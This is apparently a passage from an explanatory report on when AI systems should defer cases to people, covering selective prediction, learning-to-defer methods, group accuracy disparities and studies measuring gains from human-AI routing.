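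Deferral could still appeal to someone who mainly fears unnoticed errors. When people check Model A's answers, 38 hard cases still end up wrong, and nobody notices the error in 32 of them. People working alone fail on 70, but they often know they are stuck. If they recognise at least 55% of those failures, deferral leaves fewer unnoticed errors but also produces 32 fewer right answers.

### Answering fewer cases to make fewer errors

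Selective prediction means letting a model decline some cases. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out how to balance errors against refusals. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, the model should answer when its chance of being right is at least 1 − c.

When a person takes over, c includes the chance that the person gets the case wrong. The threshold should therefore be lower for hard cases, as it was for people deciding whether to accept an AI's answer, so it shouldn't be the same for all cases.

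*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a selective model with two numbers. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those cases, here its error rate. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers the error rate. The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate against coverage. Model A has an error rate of 5.8% at full coverage. If its confidence perfectly separated routine cases from hard ones, the rate would be 2% at 90% coverage. If its confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, the rate would stay at 5.8% however many cases it declined.

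Accuracy on the answered cases means little without coverage, the share of cases the model answers, since a model could score 100% by answering one easy question. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares methods at the same coverage.

The curve also depends on how developers measure confidence. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), small language models answered the 80% of questions on which their confidence was highest. On one set of science questions, Qwen-7B got 36.9% of these wrong when its confidence was based on the average probability of the words in its answer, and 27.1% when it was based on a separate check of its own answer. The self-check helped less on questions that invite common misconceptions, where a different probability score did better. A self-check can make the results worse if it gives wrong answers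 higher confidence than right ones.

### Some groups gain less than others

A rising average can again hide a failure. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested models on five datasets. As the models answered fewer cases, average accuracy rose on all five, but accuracy for the lowest-scoring group often rose little or even fell.

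In one task, models judged whether one sentence follows from another. When they answered only half of the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. When models classified hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as models answered fewer cases. On chest X-rays, where models can learn to use a chest tube as a sign of fluid around the lung, the worst group's accuracy rose at first and then fell.

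This happens because the model is sometimes confidently wrong about a whole group. Suppose it gets 40 of a group's 100 cases right, and the 40 cases with the lowest confidence are half right and half wrong. Dropping those cases leaves it right on 20 of 60, so its accuracy falls from 40% to 33%. In a group where it gets 90 of 100 right, dropping the ten least confident cases, also half right and half wrong, raises its accuracy to 94%. Jones and colleagues prove more generally that, for a common family of symmetric distributions, declining cases helps if accuracy starts above 50% and hurts if it starts below.

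They also found a partial remedy, which was to train models to minimise the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. The groups then started out with similar accuracy, and answering fewer cases improved accuracy in every group. However, this training needs data that record each case's group. The experiments also leave out what happens to the declined cases. If the people who take over are good at the worst group's cases, passing on more of them could benefit that group.

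### Learning who should take each case

An AI's confidence measures only how likely the AI is to be right, but whether it should hand a case to a person also depends on how likely that person is to be right. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing learning to defer, a method that takes both into account.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes a system with a classifier, which produces an answer, and a rejector, which decides whether to use that answer or pass the case to an expert. Both learn from examples that include the expert's decisions. In the simplest case, the system loses 1 point whenever the final answer is wrong, whether it came from the classifier or the expert. The best policy is then to defer whenever the expert is more likely than the classifier to be right. Training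 on this loss is difficult because it jumps between 0 and 1, so Mozannar and Sontag devised a smoother one that leads to the same policy.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, rank cases by

(person's error rate on the case) − (AI's error rate on the case)

and give the AI the cases with the highest values. In the worked example with Model A, the difference is 1 point for routine cases (3% − 2%) and 30 points for hard ones (70% − 40%). If Model A could take only 100 of the 1,000 cases, it should take the hard ones, which is the opposite of what deferring by confidence would do.

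Researchers tried dividing cases between doctors and an algorithm, using photographs of the retina that can show an eye disease caused by diabetes. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5% and the algorithm alone 4%, but a good division of the cases lowered it to 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the cases, so doctors could skip those, and more than one doctor could look at each of the rest. Part of the improvement came from these extra opinions.

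Most learning-to-defer methods assume that an expert's reliability is fixed. Mou and Wynn (2026) argue in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that it varies with fatigue and other influences. Their system uses the expert's recent results to decide whether to defer, and it outperformed earlier methods on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection.

### How much does deferral add in practice?

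The gain over using the AI alone is

share of cases deferred × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those cases)

so it can be large only if people beat the AI by a wide margin on many cases, and the system can find them.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for cases worth handing to people among questions on general knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini got 68.9% right, while the majority answer of several people recruited online was right 49.9% of the time. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items, so perfect routing could add at most 8.9 points. Routing by confidence reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four of the 952 test items. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the true gain could well be zero.

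In the earlier fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI was right on 87.7% of sentences and the majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences (15% of the total) where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences, which probably inflates the result a little, although a range of other thresholds also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

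In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky worked out the best division of labour before testing it. They measured how often people are right at each level of AI confidence by having online participants judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true, after seeing the probability that GPT-4o gave. If the AI gives a statement probability x of being true, it will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, so it should decide alone wherever that exceeds people's accuracy. When the AI put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was more confident, they did worse than if they had followed it. The best policy was therefore to give people the statements with an AI probability between 33% and 69%, along with the prediction, and let the AI decide the rest.

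They then tested five policies on new participants. The table adds the AI's accuracy when it decides everything.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's prediction | 68.9% |
| People, with the prediction | 72.3% |
| People, with only a low, middle or high prediction | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without the prediction | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with the prediction | 74.9% |

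The best policy scored 1.6 points higher than the AI alone. Nearly all of the gain came from dividing the cases between the AI and people, because a prediction near 50% gives a person very little information.

The most recent study found more room to improve accuracy by handing cases to people, but no reliable way to do it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 3,957 items on subjects such as deceptive AI, unsafe actions by agents, and bias. Groups of three people got 62.5% right and a Claude Sonnet model got 65.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of items, so perfect routing would have reached 78.0%. But the model was right and people wrong on another 15.5%, and a router has to distinguish these items from the ones people got right. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and other settings.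 Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was better.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes down to who does better on the cases where the AI's confidence is low.

| Study | Cases with low AI confidence | AI right | People right | Gain from routing |
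|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 280 sentences | 60.5% | 71.3% | 1.6 points |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Statements the AI put at 50% | 50% | 62% | 1.6 points |
| Xu and colleagues | 122 questions | 37.7% | 28.4% | 0.4 points |

Many of the questions in the study by Xu and colleagues needed specialist knowledge that the participants lacked, so the questions on which the AI had low confidence were often hard for them too. This resembles the worked example, where deferral gives people the cases they are worst at. The result might have been different if the participants had been experts.

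Handing over low-confidence cases also works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI's accuracy rose steadily with its confidence. On the deception questions used by Xu and colleagues, confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Shi and colleagues found that, given one right and one wrong answer, the Sonnet model stated higher confidence in the right one 73% of the time, and a Gemini model did so 68%. At these rates, many confident errors never reach a person.

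Shi and colleagues also set a harder test. They compared routing with either people or AI alone, whichever did better, and included two datasets the router had never seen. A router that improved on the AI would still fail if people alone did better than the router.

The benefit of handing cases back to people may shrink as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search, replaced GPT-4o. The new model would be right on 86.4% of statements by itself. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but it would gain only 0.4 points over the AI alone. They based these estimates on people's behaviour in 2024 and did not run a new experiment. When they checked 20 of the model's apparent errors, 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous answer key, so people may have even less room to improve on the model than the estimate implies.

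### What should the person see?

A system can hand a case to a person with or without the AI's answer. In the worked example, showing the answer is clearly better because Model A is right more often than not, even though seeing its answers makes people worse at correcting its errors. If people working alone do equally well whether or not Model A is right, they solve about 12 of the 40 hard cases it gets wrong and 18 of the 60 it gets right. When they see its answers, they solve only two or three of the 40 but all of the 60.

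Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. Some people saw three possible answers from the Sonnet model, each with a short argument. They did 7.3 points better than people without help on questions Sonnet had got right, but on questions it had got wrong, their accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% without help. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with help and 62.5% without. Other participants worked through subtasks set out by the Gemini model, often with its answers already filled in. Their overall accuracy was higher, at 64.5%, but on questions Gemini had got wrong it was 21.8%, compared with 36.2% without help.

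People's mistakes had thus come to resemble the model's. The share of items where a person could correct the Sonnet model fell from 12.7% to about 7%, which reduced how much any router could gain. These figures compare groups of raters and don't establish that the help caused the difference. Even so, when the model's top answer was wrong and one of its alternatives was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another.

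Showing people evidence without the AI's verdict may avoid this. Jain and colleagues found that, on sentences the AI handed to people, search results and quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, so the evidence did no harm. With this help, people and AI together reached 91.3% accuracy. Handing sentences to people without any help still worked once they had more practice, with an accuracy of 90.3%.

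Participants in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI's confident predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true. However, they saw only a probability, while raters in the other studies often saw arguments as well. Jain and colleagues found clear over-reliance when they showed a verdict with the AI's reasoning or confidence, but not when they showed the verdict alone. People who give too little weight to a bare number may therefore give too much to a persuasive explanation.

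A system can also hand over part of a case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) divided the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects. An AI assessed all ten, and a rule chose which ones to ask a person about. On about 3,400 conference submissions, this method predicted the final review scores about as well as full human review did, with 20–30% of the human input. The method treats the human assessments as correct, so these results don't show whether the reviewers' judgements were right.

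This works only if the AI splits the task sensibly. When Xu and colleagues had a model split up the task of spotting deception in a conversation, it produced subtasks about the conversation's topic, such as gardening advice, but none about whether the other AI was behaving suspiciously. Accuracy on the deception questions didn't improve.

### Scoring a system that defers

*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on AI agents in companies, counts human review as part of the system under test. It also distinguishes deferral, where an agent finishes a task and sends the result to a person for review, from correctly concluding that a question has no definite answer. A simple count of refusals would mix the two. For instance, a model that reports missing information in a BoardSafety case has given the right answer rather than deferred.

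A full report on Model A would show that it answers all routine cases and no hard ones, that it is right on 98% of the cases it answers, and that 92.8% of all cases end up right. The 92.8% is the figure to compare with the 96.0% that people reach by checking all of Model A's answers. To measure it, evaluators need people to work through the deferred cases, preferably with the workload they would have in practice, because tired people make more mistakes.

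Deferring the hard cases also makes errors rarer among the cases Model A keeps, so people may miss a larger share of those errors. The 92.8% figure assumes that people still catch 90% of errors on routine cases, so an evaluator should remeasure that rate after deferral begins.
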